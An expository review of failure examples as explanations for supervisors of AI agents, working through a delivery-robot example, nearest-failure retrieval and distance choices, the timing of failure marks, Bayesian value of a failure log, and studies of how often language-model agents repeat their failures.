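# Failure examples as explanations of AI agents, and whether they help users predict failures

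## What is a failure example meant to tell the user of an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as a robot that carries goods, a program that plays a game or a language model that operates a computer. Users usually supervise these agents to some degree. Explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people, offers various ways to help them do so. Among the simplest is a failure example, a recorded case in which the agent failed, shown to the user to explain what the agent may get wrong. The case usually comes from a situation similar to the current one.

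### A robot stuck at a door

Suppose a delivery robot works in an office building. One afternoon it sets off with a heavy parcel, comes to a narrow door where a cleaner has just mopped the floor, and gets stuck in the doorway until somebody pulls it out.

At every moment of that run, the robot was in some state, which is its situation as described by the recorded features: the width of the door ahead, whether the floor was wet, and the weight of the parcel. The robot's policy, written a = π(s), is the rule, usually learned, that picked an action in each state. The trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions from the loading bay to the doorway. If nobody recorded the water, the logged state includes only the door and the parcel, and a later reader has no reason to suspect the floor.

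The same terms apply to a language model that repairs software. Its state includes the user's instruction and the current files, and an action is a command or an edit. Both agents make a sequence of decisions, and Baier, Keane and colleagues point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that methods for explaining single decisions fall short for that reason. These methods may show which features influenced one action, but they don't show how the action serves the agent's longer-term aim. The robot's important choice may have been to turn into the wet corridor, well before anything looked wrong.

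Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018), in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, distinguish between failures, errors and faults. A failure is a departure of the system's behaviour from what is ideal, normal or correct. An error is a system state that can lead to a failure, and a fault is whatever causes that state. In the case of the stuck robot, the failure was the blocked delivery, the error may have been slipping wheels, and the fault may have been the water. A failure log, which stores the records that examples are drawn from, can describe a failure and its circumstances even when the error and the fault are unknown. Honig and Oron-Gilad cite research suggesting that the link between symptom and cause is often unclear even to trained roboticists.

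Somebody also has to decide which cases enter the log. *ACTER* (2024), a method for explaining policies learned by trial and error, uses a function F(s) that equals 1 if a failure occurs in state s and 0 otherwise. A developer can write F to pick out car crashes, and a user with no technical training can write another F that picks out driving faster than he likes. But a function of single states has trouble with failures in which no single moment may look wrong. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) sorted complaints about language-model agents from a collection of 163,487 Reddit posts into 23 categories, one of which is agents that keep running, using up time and computing power, without making progress. The categories all concern departures from how the user expected the agent to carry out the work, so an agent can finish the job and still fail by the paper's definition.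 If the delivery robot gets through the door but scrapes the frame, whether a later user sees that case depends on whose definition of failure was used for the log.

### A warning about this door, or a lesson about the robot

Researchers distinguish local explanations, which analyse a specific action of the agent, from global ones, which describe its overall policy (*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2022). A failure example can serve either purpose. Suppose the robot is approaching another narrow door and the supervisor's screen shows the earlier failure. The supervisor could take it as a warning that the robot may get stuck at this door, or as a lesson that the robot generally does badly at narrow doors, or on wet floors, or under load. The supervisor can forget the warning once the robot is past the door, but needs to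 remember the lesson next week, when there is no example on the screen.

A failure example given as a warning fits the standard terms only loosely, because a local explanation normally accounts for an action the agent has chosen, while a warning concerns an outcome that may never happen. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) describes a closer match, case-based content, which is a past example, good or bad, that bears on the present decision, typically the most similar prior case. The paper distinguishes this from historic performance, a summary figure over many cases. A failure example is case-based content with the good cases left out, so a supervisor who sees only the time the robot got stuck doesn't learn how often it got through.

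Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that explanations of single cases can help people understand an agent's whole policy. They explained a game-playing agent's decisions one at a time and asked participants at the end to describe how the agent worked. But the game had only 14 decisions, and participants saw them all. A user shown a single failure has to infer much more about the policy from that one case.

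If the user learns the lesson, it changes their mental model, their working idea of how the agent behaves and where it goes wrong. According to Anderson and colleagues, a good mental model lets a person understand the system's behaviour, and a very good one lets them predict it. The most important part for a supervisor is the error boundary, which *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines as the division between the inputs on which an AI system is right and those on which it is wrong. The paper represents the true boundary as a function that gives "true" or "false" for each input, and the user's mental model as a second such function over the features the user can see. Those features may differ from the system's own. For example, the delivery robot may measure the exact weight of a box that the supervisor can only see, and the supervisor may see a puddle that the robot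 has no sensor to detect.

The user's existing beliefs can also limit what the example teaches. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) recruited people with 50 to 100 hours of practice at the strategy game StarCraft 2 to play alongside a trained agent. These players had long experience with computer opponents in commercial games, and they arrived with expectations about game AI that the researchers found impressively wrong and often hard to change. Honig and Oron-Gilad also report findings that people hold separate beliefs about parts of a system, which are not necessarily consistent with each other. A supervisor could therefore learn a lesson about doors without changing her view of the robot's general competence.

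### Before, during and after the failure

A supervisor can anticipate a failure, notice it or diagnose it. She anticipates it if, before the robot reaches the door, she expects the robot to get stuck there. She notices it if she sees the wheels spinning and realises that something is wrong. She diagnoses it if she works out afterwards whether the door, the water or the parcel caused it.

A user may be good at one of these without being good at the others. A supervisor may have learned that the robot gets stuck on the third floor on Mondays, and keep it off that floor, without knowing that the cleaners mop on Mondays. She may also correctly diagnose a worn bearing, but that won't help her predict the failure if she can't see any sign of the wear beforehand. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) uses a related division from research on situation awareness, a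 person's grasp of what is going on around them. Its levels are perceiving the current state of the world, comprehending the agent's current decision-making, and projecting what the agent will do. Anticipating a failure is a kind of projection. Diagnosis has no exact counterpart among these levels because it explains a failure that has already happened.

Much of the research on robot failures deals with what happens after the failure. Honig and Oron-Gilad's model of failure handling begins with communicating a failure to the user and ends with the user solving it. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021) concerns a robot that cannot continue without help, for instance because a tool is out of reach, and judges an explanation by whether the user correctly understands the cause and supplies a remedy. An explanation can succeed at both and still come too late to prevent the failure.

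Mittal and colleagues questioned 73 experienced users of AI agents. The failures these users rated as most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice, which is a reason not to rely on catching failures as they occur. Users who had met a given failure rated it as easier to notice than did users who only found it plausible. This does not show that failure examples, which give users a kind of second-hand experience, make failures easier to notice. The ratings are opinions, and users can report having met a failure only if they noticed it.

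The supervisor needs to anticipate failures because she can make each of her choices only for a limited time. She can give the parcel to the robot or carry it herself, turn to other work or watch, and leave the controls alone or take over in the corridor. In the road tests in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026), the safety driver had the same options in a more dangerous setting. He engaged the self-driving mode, monitored the car and took over if its driving became unsafe. Watching everything doesn't solve the problem, because it can take longer than doing the work. One Reddit user whom Mittal and colleagues paraphrase complained that babysitting the agent took several times longer than working alone. The supervisor can't rely on the agent's overall record either. Cancro and colleagues observe that knowing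 an agent is right 99 times in 100 doesn't help a user determine whether the present case is the one it gets wrong.

The supervisor doesn't need to know the exact probability that the robot will get stuck, only whether it is high enough to justify taking over. A game that Bansal and colleagues ran with paid online workers shows how to calculate this threshold. An AI system named Marvin advised on whether objects on an assembly line were defective, and the worker accepted or overrode the advice. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong; overriding earned and cost nothing. If p is the chance that Marvin is wrong, accepting yields on average 4(1 − p) − 16p = 4 − 20p cents, so accepting is worthwhile only when p is below 0.2. With a gain G and a loss L, the threshold is G/(G + L). The same kind of calculation applies to the supervisor at the door, and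 her threshold drops as the possible damage grows. A failure example is useful to her if it corrects her judgment of which side of the threshold a delivery is on. An example that makes her take over at every door only replaces what Cancro and colleagues call missed interventions with bad ones.

### Why show a case, and why one case may mislead

One argument for failure examples is that users are likely to remember them. According to studies collected by Honig and Oron-Gilad, people recall information more easily when it is visual, concrete and specific. A cue also brings back a memory more readily when it resembles what the person first took in. A picture of a robot stuck in a doorway should therefore be easier to remember than a statement that the robot is less reliable in confined spaces, and seeing a similar doorway may bring the picture to mind. But these findings are about memory in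 general, and they don't show whether remembering a failure helps a supervisor predict others.

An example also requires no access to the agent's internals. By contrast, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) computes a failure score from features inside the policy. It splits the score exactly into one term per feature, each a weight multiplied by how far that feature has drifted from its average in successful runs. For a robot arm that failed to pick up a bowl, the largest terms showed that the policy closed the gripper before it represented the bowl as within reach. In the self-driving study, Kenny and colleagues went further and replaced the last layer of the car's planning network with one that passes through named concepts such as "close to cyclist". Users can rarely inspect an agent's features or replace its layers. They must often infer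 causes from what they can observe of the robot, together with their expectations and familiar stories about robots, as *Helping or watching it happen* notes. A failure example adds to those observations, but the record of the stuck delivery robot includes only the door, the floor and the parcel, not how the policy represented them. The analysis of the robot arm has the opposite limit, since it covers what the policy represented but not the bowl itself.

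Examples may also suit the way people already think. People often handle a new situation by recalling an old one, and Kenny and colleagues note that cognitive models of human reasoning and memory inspired case-based reasoning, a classical approach in AI. This is a reason to try examples but not much more, because people also draw wrong conclusions from cases.

One case may not generalise. The robot got stuck at a narrow door, on a wet floor, with a heavy parcel, and the record is equally consistent with trouble from any one of these or any combination. In Bansal and colleagues' game, Marvin erred on small circles. One worker lost money on a small red circle and learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost again on small blue ones. She needed several more mistakes to see that colour was irrelevant. Bansal and colleagues call such a mental model over-fitted. The opposite mistake,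 an over-generalised model, would be to distrust Marvin on all small shapes. A supervisor who over-fitted to the delivery robot's failure would relax when the parcel was light, while one who over-generalised would stop sending the robot through doors.

Seeing the same failure again does not by itself correct a user's mistaken explanation of it. In one of Kenny and colleagues' tests on a private track, the car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver thought the cone was the cause. The concept display instead indicated a stopped vehicle ahead, though there was none. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped at the same place. More recordings of the original failure could not have corrected the driver, because the cone would have been in all of them.

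To draw a lesson from a failure example, the supervisor must identify which feature of the case caused the failure, but the example can be a sound warning even if she doesn't know the cause, as long as the present state shares it. For example, a robot might have failed while carrying a heavy parcel over a wet floor towards a narrow door. If it approaches a narrow door under the same conditions again, she has good reason to walk over. If the floor is dry this time, she has to guess whether the wet floor caused the earlier failure. The value of the warning therefore depends heavily on how similar the example is to the present state.

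A failure example that closely resembles a new situation helps a user predict what the agent will do only if the agent behaves similarly in similar states. Druce and colleagues trained an agent on the video game Amidar until it consistently finished most or all of the first level, then made small changes, such as removing enemies or marking parts of the board as already visited. The agent's score fell sharply because it had memorised good actions for the states it usually met, and these did not carry over even to very similar ones. An agent's failures may be just as specific to particular states, and a single failure example does not show a user how brittle the agent is. The severity of the problem varies with the training method. In another game, CoinRun, after training on 10,000 variants of the environment, one algorithm generalised to 90 per cent of new variants and the kind used for Amidar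 to 80 per cent.

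## How is a failure from a similar state chosen and shown?

Developers have to prepare failure examples in advance. They run the agent many times and record the states and actions of each run. Someone labels the runs that failed and marks the state where each one went wrong. The developers also choose which features describe a state and how to measure the distance between two descriptions. While the agent is working for a user, a program compares the current state with the marked states and displays the nearest case.

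In symbols, the example for the present state s is

f*(s) = argmin d(φ(s), φ(f)), taken over all failures f in the log.

Here φ turns a state into a list of numbers, d is the distance between two lists, and "argmin" means the failure with the smallest distance. φ(f) describes the marked state of failure f, not the whole run. People have to choose φ, d and which state to mark, and changing any of these can change which failure the supervisor sees.

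### Labelling the runs

If a task has a clear goal, a program can label the failures, but the program may be wrong. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built computer tasks to find out where language-model agents fail. They accepted a task only if a reference solution passed its automatic check and doing nothing failed it. A separate AI reviewer then looked for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked solutions, and found faulty tasks that had passed this first screening. Without such precautions, a failure log can contain many failures caused by faulty checks rather than by the agent.

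Huang and colleagues also log each error separately, so one failed run can produce several entries. Each entry records the wrong or omitted action, the point in the task where it happened, the condition that triggered it and the action that would have corrected it. The stuck delivery robot might have two entries, one for turning into the wet corridor and one for spinning its wheels in the doorway.

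### Marking the moment

A failure is easiest to mark at the moment it becomes visible, but this is often long after the mistake. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by coding agents built on seven language models from 2025. Human annotators marked the error that decided the outcome (median step 7), the point after which the agent never recovered (about step 12), and the first visible sign of trouble (about step 16). In one run, the agent tried to enter a code repository at step 2, but the command failed without any message. The agent then built an entire website in the wrong folder, and no error appeared until step 23.

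The delay depends on the kind of mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) measured it in failed runs from the Who&When collection. The median distance from origin to symptom was 5 steps for invented facts, 6 for bad decisions and 8.5 for misread observations, though there were only ten cases of the last kind. Some failures never show. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) calls a failure silent if the run doesn't solve the task but ends on a step that the labellers considered correct.

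The marked state determines when the example appears on the supervisor's screen. If it is the robot wedged in the doorway with its speed at zero, the example appears only once the robot is wedged again, when the supervisor no longer needs the warning. If it is the turn into the wet corridor, the example can appear while she still has time to walk over. But a state this early looks ordinary, and the robot may have passed through many like it without trouble. Zhao and colleagues had an AI monitor read only the opening steps of coding runs, and it flagged at most 8.7 per cent of the failures before the agent was past recovery. A sensible compromise is to search the log by the early state and display the late one too, so that the supervisor sees both the turn into the corridor and the robot wedged in the doorway.

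Finding the early state is hard. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) defines it as the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success, assuming the steps before it stayed the same and the steps after it went well. In practice, a person or a language model usually judges which step this is by reading the record. *TrajAudit* (2026), an automatic method for diagnosing coding agents, often picks a later step, where a flawed plan first shows in the agent's actions. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that nobody can tell from a finished transcript whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. They want researchers to stop the run at the suspected point, change only the part of the agent's history identified as the cause, and let the agent continue.

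Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted a coding agent from many points in each of 47 failed runs (331 restarts per run on average) and counted how often it succeeded. The largest fall in the chance of success typically came a little over a quarter of the way through the run. In one run it came at step 6, when a search led the agent to the wrong part of the program, and successes fell from 9 in 32 restarts to none.

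Four AI judges read the same runs and marked 162 first mistakes. Only 7 of these marks fell where the chance of success dropped most. When Shen and colleagues tested 95 of the marked steps directly, 64 showed no drop. A human annotator didn't do clearly better, with no drop at 5 of the 10 marks tested. The instructions may be partly responsible. The judges used the rubric from *Locating Hidden Failures*, which counts a step as an error only if the agent commits itself to something, and excludes passive reading. But 81 per cent of the decisive steps were reads, in which the agent looked at something, drew the wrong conclusion and acted on it later.

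In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually over many steps, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. A log that marks one state per failure is inaccurate for such cases, whichever state is marked. Restarting also requires a lot of resources and an exact copy of the earlier situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored saved states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. At the higher of two failure rates, 20 of 24 restored copies diverged from the original run because the saved state did not include the position of the random-number generator.

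Roboticists can't restart a physical robot hundreds of times from exactly the same state, so they need a rule that doesn't require it. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* compares each failed attempt with successful ones. It finds the first phase of the task that the failed attempt never reached, and the step by which a fixed share of the successful attempts had reached that phase. It marks the failure as starting at that step, or when the robot last dropped the object, if that was earlier. The paper leaves earlier frames out of the failure class because the robot may still have been acting as it does in successful attempts. This rule is easy to apply, but because it relies on missing progress, it again dates the failure later than the mistake.

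### Distance between features

Once the states in the log are marked, the program needs a way to measure the distance between two states. The simplest is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between their lists of features, found by subtracting feature by feature, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. Two states are then similar if their recorded features have similar values. But features measured in different units, such as kilograms and centimetres, have no common scale, so someone has to decide how much a difference in one counts relative to a difference in the other.

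An invented example shows how much this matters. The delivery robot is approaching an 80 cm door over a wet floor with a 10 kg parcel, and the log contains two failures, A and B. The developer scores a wet floor as 1 and a dry floor as 0, and divides weight by 10 kg. The last two columns of the table differ only in the number the developer divides door width by.

| | Floor | Parcel | Door | Distance (width ÷ 20 cm) | Distance (width ÷ 10 cm) |
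|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present state | wet | 10 kg | 80 cm | | |
| Failure A | wet | 10 kg | 60 cm | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Failure B | dry | 12 kg | 78 cm | 1.02 | 1.04 |

When width is divided by 20 cm, failure A differs from the present state only by 20/20 = 1, while B is at a distance of √(1² + 0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.02. The supervisor sees A and may worry about the floor. When width is divided by 10 cm, A is at a distance of 2.00 and B at 1.04, so she sees B and may worry about the parcel or the door. The choice switches from A to B when the divisor falls below about 19.5 cm, even though the robot has not changed. If the log did not record the floor, B would be much closer to the present state with either divisor.

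The supervisor can check the choice because she can see the floor, parcel and door. She may still weigh them differently, for example if she knows that an 80 cm door has never given the robot any trouble. Instead of guessing the weights, developers can take them from the trained network, so that features with more influence on its output count for more. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) describe several such schemes in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of explanations that use real cases, but doubt whether the weights reliably reflect how the network works.

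### Distance inside the network

An agent may respond differently to two situations with similar raw features. Many methods therefore compare the values a neural network computes from each input, usually those in its last hidden layer, just before the output. For a robot with a learned policy, two states would be similar if they produced similar values in that layer. This can pick up patterns that no developer thought to define as a feature. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) warns that no single measure suits every kind of explanation.

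Users often can't see why two cases count as similar under this kind of distance. In an example from Poché and colleagues, two objects are both red and round, and a person may think the colour matters when the network's output depends on the shape. The two cases may also look nothing alike. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, found that a network could classify butterflies and moths accurately even though people thought its nearest neighbours looked dissimilar. They collected human judgments about which of two images was closer to a third, and trained a network on both these judgments and the correct classes. Laypeople who saw neighbours from this network classified chest X-rays with 79.1 per cent accuracy, 15.3 per cent higher than with neighbours from an ordinary classifier.

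These people were classifying images, not predicting what an agent would do. A neighbour that the user finds similar helps her judge an X-ray because the label describes the X-ray. Whether an agent fails also depends on its policy, so if the distance follows only the supervisor's sense of similarity, she may see a corridor that looks just like the present one but that the robot's policy handles quite differently. Similarly, Liu and colleagues say that explaining a prediction with neighbours from a second network trained only to match human judgment amounts to persuasion rather than justification, so they trained one network on both tasks.

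### Distance in actions

Two states can share almost every feature and still be many steps apart. For example, the robot could be outside a door on the second floor or outside an identical door on the third, but to get from one to the other it has to cross the building and take a lift. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) measures distance by reachability, the number of actions that lead from one state to the other.

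RACCER looks for counterfactual states, not failures. A counterfactual state is one like the present state but changed so that the agent acts differently, and the aim is to show a user what would have to happen before the agent chose another action. The method starts from the present state x and builds a tree of possible action sequences. It scores each sequence A that might lead to the desired action a′ by

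L(x, A, a′) = αR(x, A) + βF(x, A) + γS(x, A, a′),

where α, β and γ are weights and lower scores are better. R is the number of actions in the sequence. F is high if the agent would be unlikely to take those actions itself, and S is the estimated chance that the agent would not choose a′ on arrival. From the states in which the agent does choose a′, RACCER returns the one with the lowest score.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested RACCER on a small grid game in which an agent must line up with a dragon and shoot it, while trees and walls grow back in the way. They compared it with GANterfactual-RL, which generates counterfactual states by altering the present state and ignores the path between the two. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had 63 participants who saw RACCER's explanations and 58 who saw GANterfactual-RL's. For each of two agents, participants studied ten states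 with counterfactuals, then predicted the agent's action in ten new states without explanations. The RACCER group was right 76.19 per cent of the time and the other group 70.94 per cent, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0185). When participants had to choose the agent better suited to a given aim, such as keeping costs low, the groups did not differ significantly (53.17 per cent correct with RACCER and 58.62 per cent with GANterfactual-RL).

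This is modest support for reachability. The two methods also differ in other ways. In this game, the agent would choose the action in question in all of RACCER's counterfactual states, but in only 58 per cent of the other method's. The study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show how much either method helped. And participants predicted the agent's actions rather than its failures.

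Using reachability to search a failure log would also take some changes. A robot carrying a 10 kg parcel can't reach a logged state in which it carried 12 kg, so the developer would have to count the steps to any sufficiently similar state. The search also needs a simulator or another way to try out actions, which a game provides and an office building doesn't. The distance can also differ by direction, since a robot may slide into a doorway in one step and need twenty to get out. A supervisor would probably agree that a failure two steps ahead is near enough to matter for a warning, but she might still think the stuck robot on the third floor is relevant to the identical door on the second.

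She might also care more about why the robot failed than about where it is. Huang and colleagues group failures by cause. They turn the written explanation of each failure into a list of numbers, compare the lists, and ask a language model to decide doubtful pairs. Forgetting to save a spreadsheet and forgetting to save a database export then count as similar failures. Trying to save a file and getting an error counts as a different one, although the file is missing in all three cases. This method can't directly compare an old failure with the present state, because the robot hasn't failed yet and so there is no explanation to compare. A program can, however, check whether the condition that triggered the old failure holds now. Huang and colleagues test whether they have the right condition by building new tasks that keep it and change the rest, and checking whether the agent repeats the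 error.

### What appears on the screen

Microsoft has published a design pattern for example-based explanations, a short guide for people who build AI products. It recommends showing one or more cases similar to the user's input, each with its own explanation, when explaining a single case may not be enough. The designer and an AI specialist define what counts as similar and retrieve the best matches. They should include examples that illustrate different kinds of similarity, avoid near-duplicates, and let the user ask for more. The guide warns against similarity criteria that mean nothing to users and against showing too few or too many examples for the situation.

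Using a distance inside a network can easily lead to the first pitfall. Whether one failure is enough depends on how much time the supervisor has. When A and B are almost equally near, as in the invented example, seeing both would show her that the floor and the door are each worth checking, but she may have time for only one if the robot is already rolling towards the door. Microsoft lists greater trust and better prediction of the system's behaviour among the benefits, but gives no measurements. Greater trust is an odd goal for failure examples, since some of them should make the user trust the agent less.

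The designer also has to choose between a still picture and a clip. A supervisor can take in a still at a glance, but a still isn't enough if the cause of the failure came earlier. *ASQ-IT* (2023), a system that lets users query an agent's behaviour and watch it on video, was tested with faulty driving agents. Each combined two agents with a trigger event, such as being in a certain lane below another car. A still of the resulting collision might leave out the trigger, while a clip would include it if it started early enough. For the coding agent that worked in the wrong folder, a full replay would run from step 2 to step 23, so two stills with a note of the steps between them would probably serve the user better.

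Whatever the format, the display should mark how the old case differs from the present one. Real cases usually differ in several ways at once. The nearest-neighbour counterfactuals in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), for instance, often showed a ship in a different position as well. For failure A, the screen could show "same floor, same parcel, door 20 cm narrower", so that the supervisor can discount the example if she thinks the narrow door caused the failure. She also needs to see what the robot did and what happened as a result. She can learn what to watch for from "Drove on at normal speed, wheels slipped, stuck for six minutes", but not from a picture of a stationary robot, which could equally have stopped to let somebody pass.

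The distance itself is harder to show because a supervisor can't tell whether a value of 1.02 is large. The designer could say how the match compares with others, for example that most deliveries have a closer failure in the log than this one. The supervisor needs this comparison because the formula always returns a failure, even if the nearest one is as different as a fall on the stairs. Poché and colleagues note that where data are sparse, the nearest case may be too far away to be relevant.

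The usual remedy is a cut-off distance beyond which the program shows no example. RACCER also leaves some requests unanswered. In the dragon game, it found a counterfactual for only 75.4 per cent of requests, and in 80 of the 123 requests without one, a well-trained agent would never have taken the action in question. An empty screen is harder for a supervisor to interpret, because the robot may have passed through a hundred similar corridors safely or may never have been in one. She would want to step in more readily in the second case, so the display should state how many similar runs are in the log, including the successful ones.

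## How much can one failure reveal about the next?

A supervisor may understand a failure example perfectly and still predict badly, because an agent's past failures are only a partial guide to its future ones. Even if the supervisor makes no mistakes, how much past failures reveal depends on the agent and the log.

### What a near failure adds

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the delivery robot fails in 20 per cent of the states in which the supervisor must decide whether to step in (the base rate). The system treats a recorded failure as near if it lies within a chosen distance of the present state. The log contains a near failure for 60 per cent of the states in which the robot will fail, and for 15 per cent of those in which it will succeed. For 1,000 states, these rates give the following counts.

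| | Near failure in the log | No near failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot fails | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Robot succeeds | 120 | 680 | 800 |

The log contains a near failure for 240 states, and the robot fails in 120 of them, so a near failure means a 50 per cent chance of failure. Without one, the chance is 80/760, or about 11 per cent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer. If F stands for failure, S for success and N for a near failure in the log, then

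P(F | N) = P(N | F)P(F) / [P(N | F)P(F) + P(N | S)P(S)] = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8) = 0.5.

A near failure comes before 60 per cent of failures and 15 per cent of successes. Finding one therefore multiplies the odds of failure by four, from 1:4 (one failure for every four successes) to 1:1.

The log would not help the supervisor if she only wanted to guess right as often as possible. Without it, she would always predict success and be right 800 times in 1,000. With it, she can still do no better than 800, because success and failure are equally likely whenever there is a near failure. The log helps her only because her mistakes have different costs. At the rates from the game with Marvin (4 cents gained or 16 lost), letting the robot through every time earns 800 × 4 − 200 × 16 = 0 cents. Taking over whenever there is a near failure earns 680 × 4 − 80 × 16 = 1,440 cents, even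 though she takes over needlessly 120 times and misses 80 failures.

### An example that always appears

This calculation assumes that the supervisor knows whether the log contains a failure close to the current state. But a system that always displays the nearest failure will show her an example in all 1,000 states. If it also hides the distance, the chance of failure stays at 20 per cent when an example appears, because one appears whether the agent is about to fail or succeed. She can still learn something by comparing the door in the picture with the door ahead, but she has to judge the distance herself.

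Even a correct "near" label can mislead if the log contains only failures. Suppose the robot has tried one doorway 400 times and another 5 times, and got stuck 4 times at each. The supervisor would find four near failures for each doorway, although the failure rate is 1 per cent at the first and 80 per cent at the second. Selective reporting can also mislead. If staff report a stuck robot only when it blocks a busy corridor, the log will contain more near failures for busy corridors even if the robot does no worse there.

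As the log grows, more states have a near failure, including states in which the robot will succeed. Suppose the share with a near failure rises from 60 to 90 per cent among states in which the robot will fail, and from 15 to 60 per cent among states in which it will succeed. A near failure then means only a 27 per cent chance of failure, but the absence of one is more reassuring, because the chance of failure without one falls to 6 per cent. The developer can offset the growth of the log by shortening the distance that counts as near.

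### Seven rules for one failure

To learn from a failure, the supervisor needs a rule about when the robot fails. The robot got stuck when the floor was wet, the parcel was heavy and the door was narrow. If we consider only rules of the form "the robot fails when all of these conditions are present", seven fit this case: wet; heavy; narrow; wet and heavy; wet and narrow; heavy and narrow; and all three.

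If the next state has all three features, all seven rules predict failure. If it has only two of them, three rules do, and if it has only one, one rule does. A supervisor with no reason to prefer any rule would therefore put the chance of failure at 100, 43 and 14 per cent respectively. In practice she would have some reason, since she knows that wheels slip on water, but she didn't learn that from the example.

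Successes eliminate possible rules. If the robot succeeds with a light parcel, a wet floor and a narrow door, the rules "wet", "narrow" and "wet and narrow" are all wrong, which leaves four. If it then succeeds with a heavy parcel, a dry floor and a narrow door, "heavy" and "heavy and narrow" are wrong too. This leaves "wet and heavy" and "all three". A run with a heavy parcel, a wet floor and a wide door would show which is right. A second failure with all three features would not eliminate any rules.

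With n features there are 2ⁿ − 1 rules of this form, so a failure with ten suspicious features fits 1,023 of them.

### Do failures recur?

There is some evidence that agents repeat their failures. In *DeepEdu-F*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran a language-model agent on 500 tasks from a financial-reasoning benchmark and confirmed 142 failures against the correct answers. Of these, 115 (81 per cent) resembled at least one later failure, 73 resembled at least five and 17 at least twenty. Related mistakes recurred even though the agent was collecting written lessons from its mistakes throughout the run.

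These figures can't replace the invented 60 per cent in the Bayes calculation. Nguyen and colleagues compared failures using a written description of each error and a diagnosis of its cause, and neither exists until the agent has failed. They also compared failures only with other failures, so they didn't count how many of the 358 solved tasks looked like an earlier failure, which the calculation also requires.

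With 142 failures, some matches would arise by chance. If any two failures had a 4 per cent chance of resembling each other, independently of the rest, about 82 per cent of failures would resemble at least one later failure, but fewer than a quarter would resemble five or more. Nguyen and colleagues, however, found that half resembled five or more. So the failures probably form groups, although the 81 per cent figure alone is weak evidence of grouping.

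A repeated error doesn't always lead to a repeated failure. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 613 pairs of errors, each made by a language-model agent within a single task. The agents recovered without help from 56.8 per cent of the later errors overall, and from 76.0 per cent of those that were the same type as the earlier error. The paper's explanation is that the agent can reuse the correction it has just found. The higher recovery rate may not apply when an error recurs in a new task, because the agent usually starts without a record of the earlier correction.

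Some failures are stable, however. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a study of 8,000 runs, examined 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently from run to run on a hard question. Automatic scoring marked 52 of them wrong, but about 30 per cent of those were scoring mistakes, because the model had given a correct answer in different words. The rest were errors that the model made in much the same way each time, and a failure example is a good guide to errors like these.

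### The same task with a different outcome

Even a failure from exactly the same state often doesn't determine what a language-model agent will do next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software repair tasks. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied repeated attempts by agents that operate a desktop computer. The table shows how often repeated attempts at one task agreed. The first two rows are estimates for five attempts, based on the ten runs.

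| Agent | Attempts | All succeed | Mixed | All fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview (coding) | 5 | 15.5% | 37.4% | 47.1% |
| Devstral-2 (coding) | 5 | 49.1% | 27.1% | 23.8% |
| Agent S3 with GPT-5 (computer use) | 10 | about 36% | about 42% | about 22% |

Part of the variation arises because language models pick words at random from a list of likely ones. Developers can turn this off by setting the temperature parameter to zero, but Bjarnason and colleagues still found variation, because the hardware and software that run the model introduce small numerical differences. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their text and then followed different strategies. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave 15 models five attempts at each task, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. Outcomes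 were still inconsistent across attempts, even for the newest models.

Only some of the variation in an agent's behaviour is linked to whether it succeeds. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated identical requests to agents that call software tools. On a scale where 1 means identical, the agents' choice and order of tools scored 0.87, and the arguments they passed to the tools scored 0.69. The variation in arguments had no significant link with success, but the agents were right 90.2 per cent of the time when their choice and order of tools was consistent, compared with 61.2 per cent when it wasn't.

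Rabanser and colleagues contrast an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks with one that fails at random at the same overall rate. For example, two robots might each fail 20 per cent of the time. The first always fails in a fifth of all states and never in the others, while the second has a 20 per cent chance of failing in every state. A past failure in the present state means that the first robot is certain to fail again, but the second robot's chance of failing is still 20 per cent.

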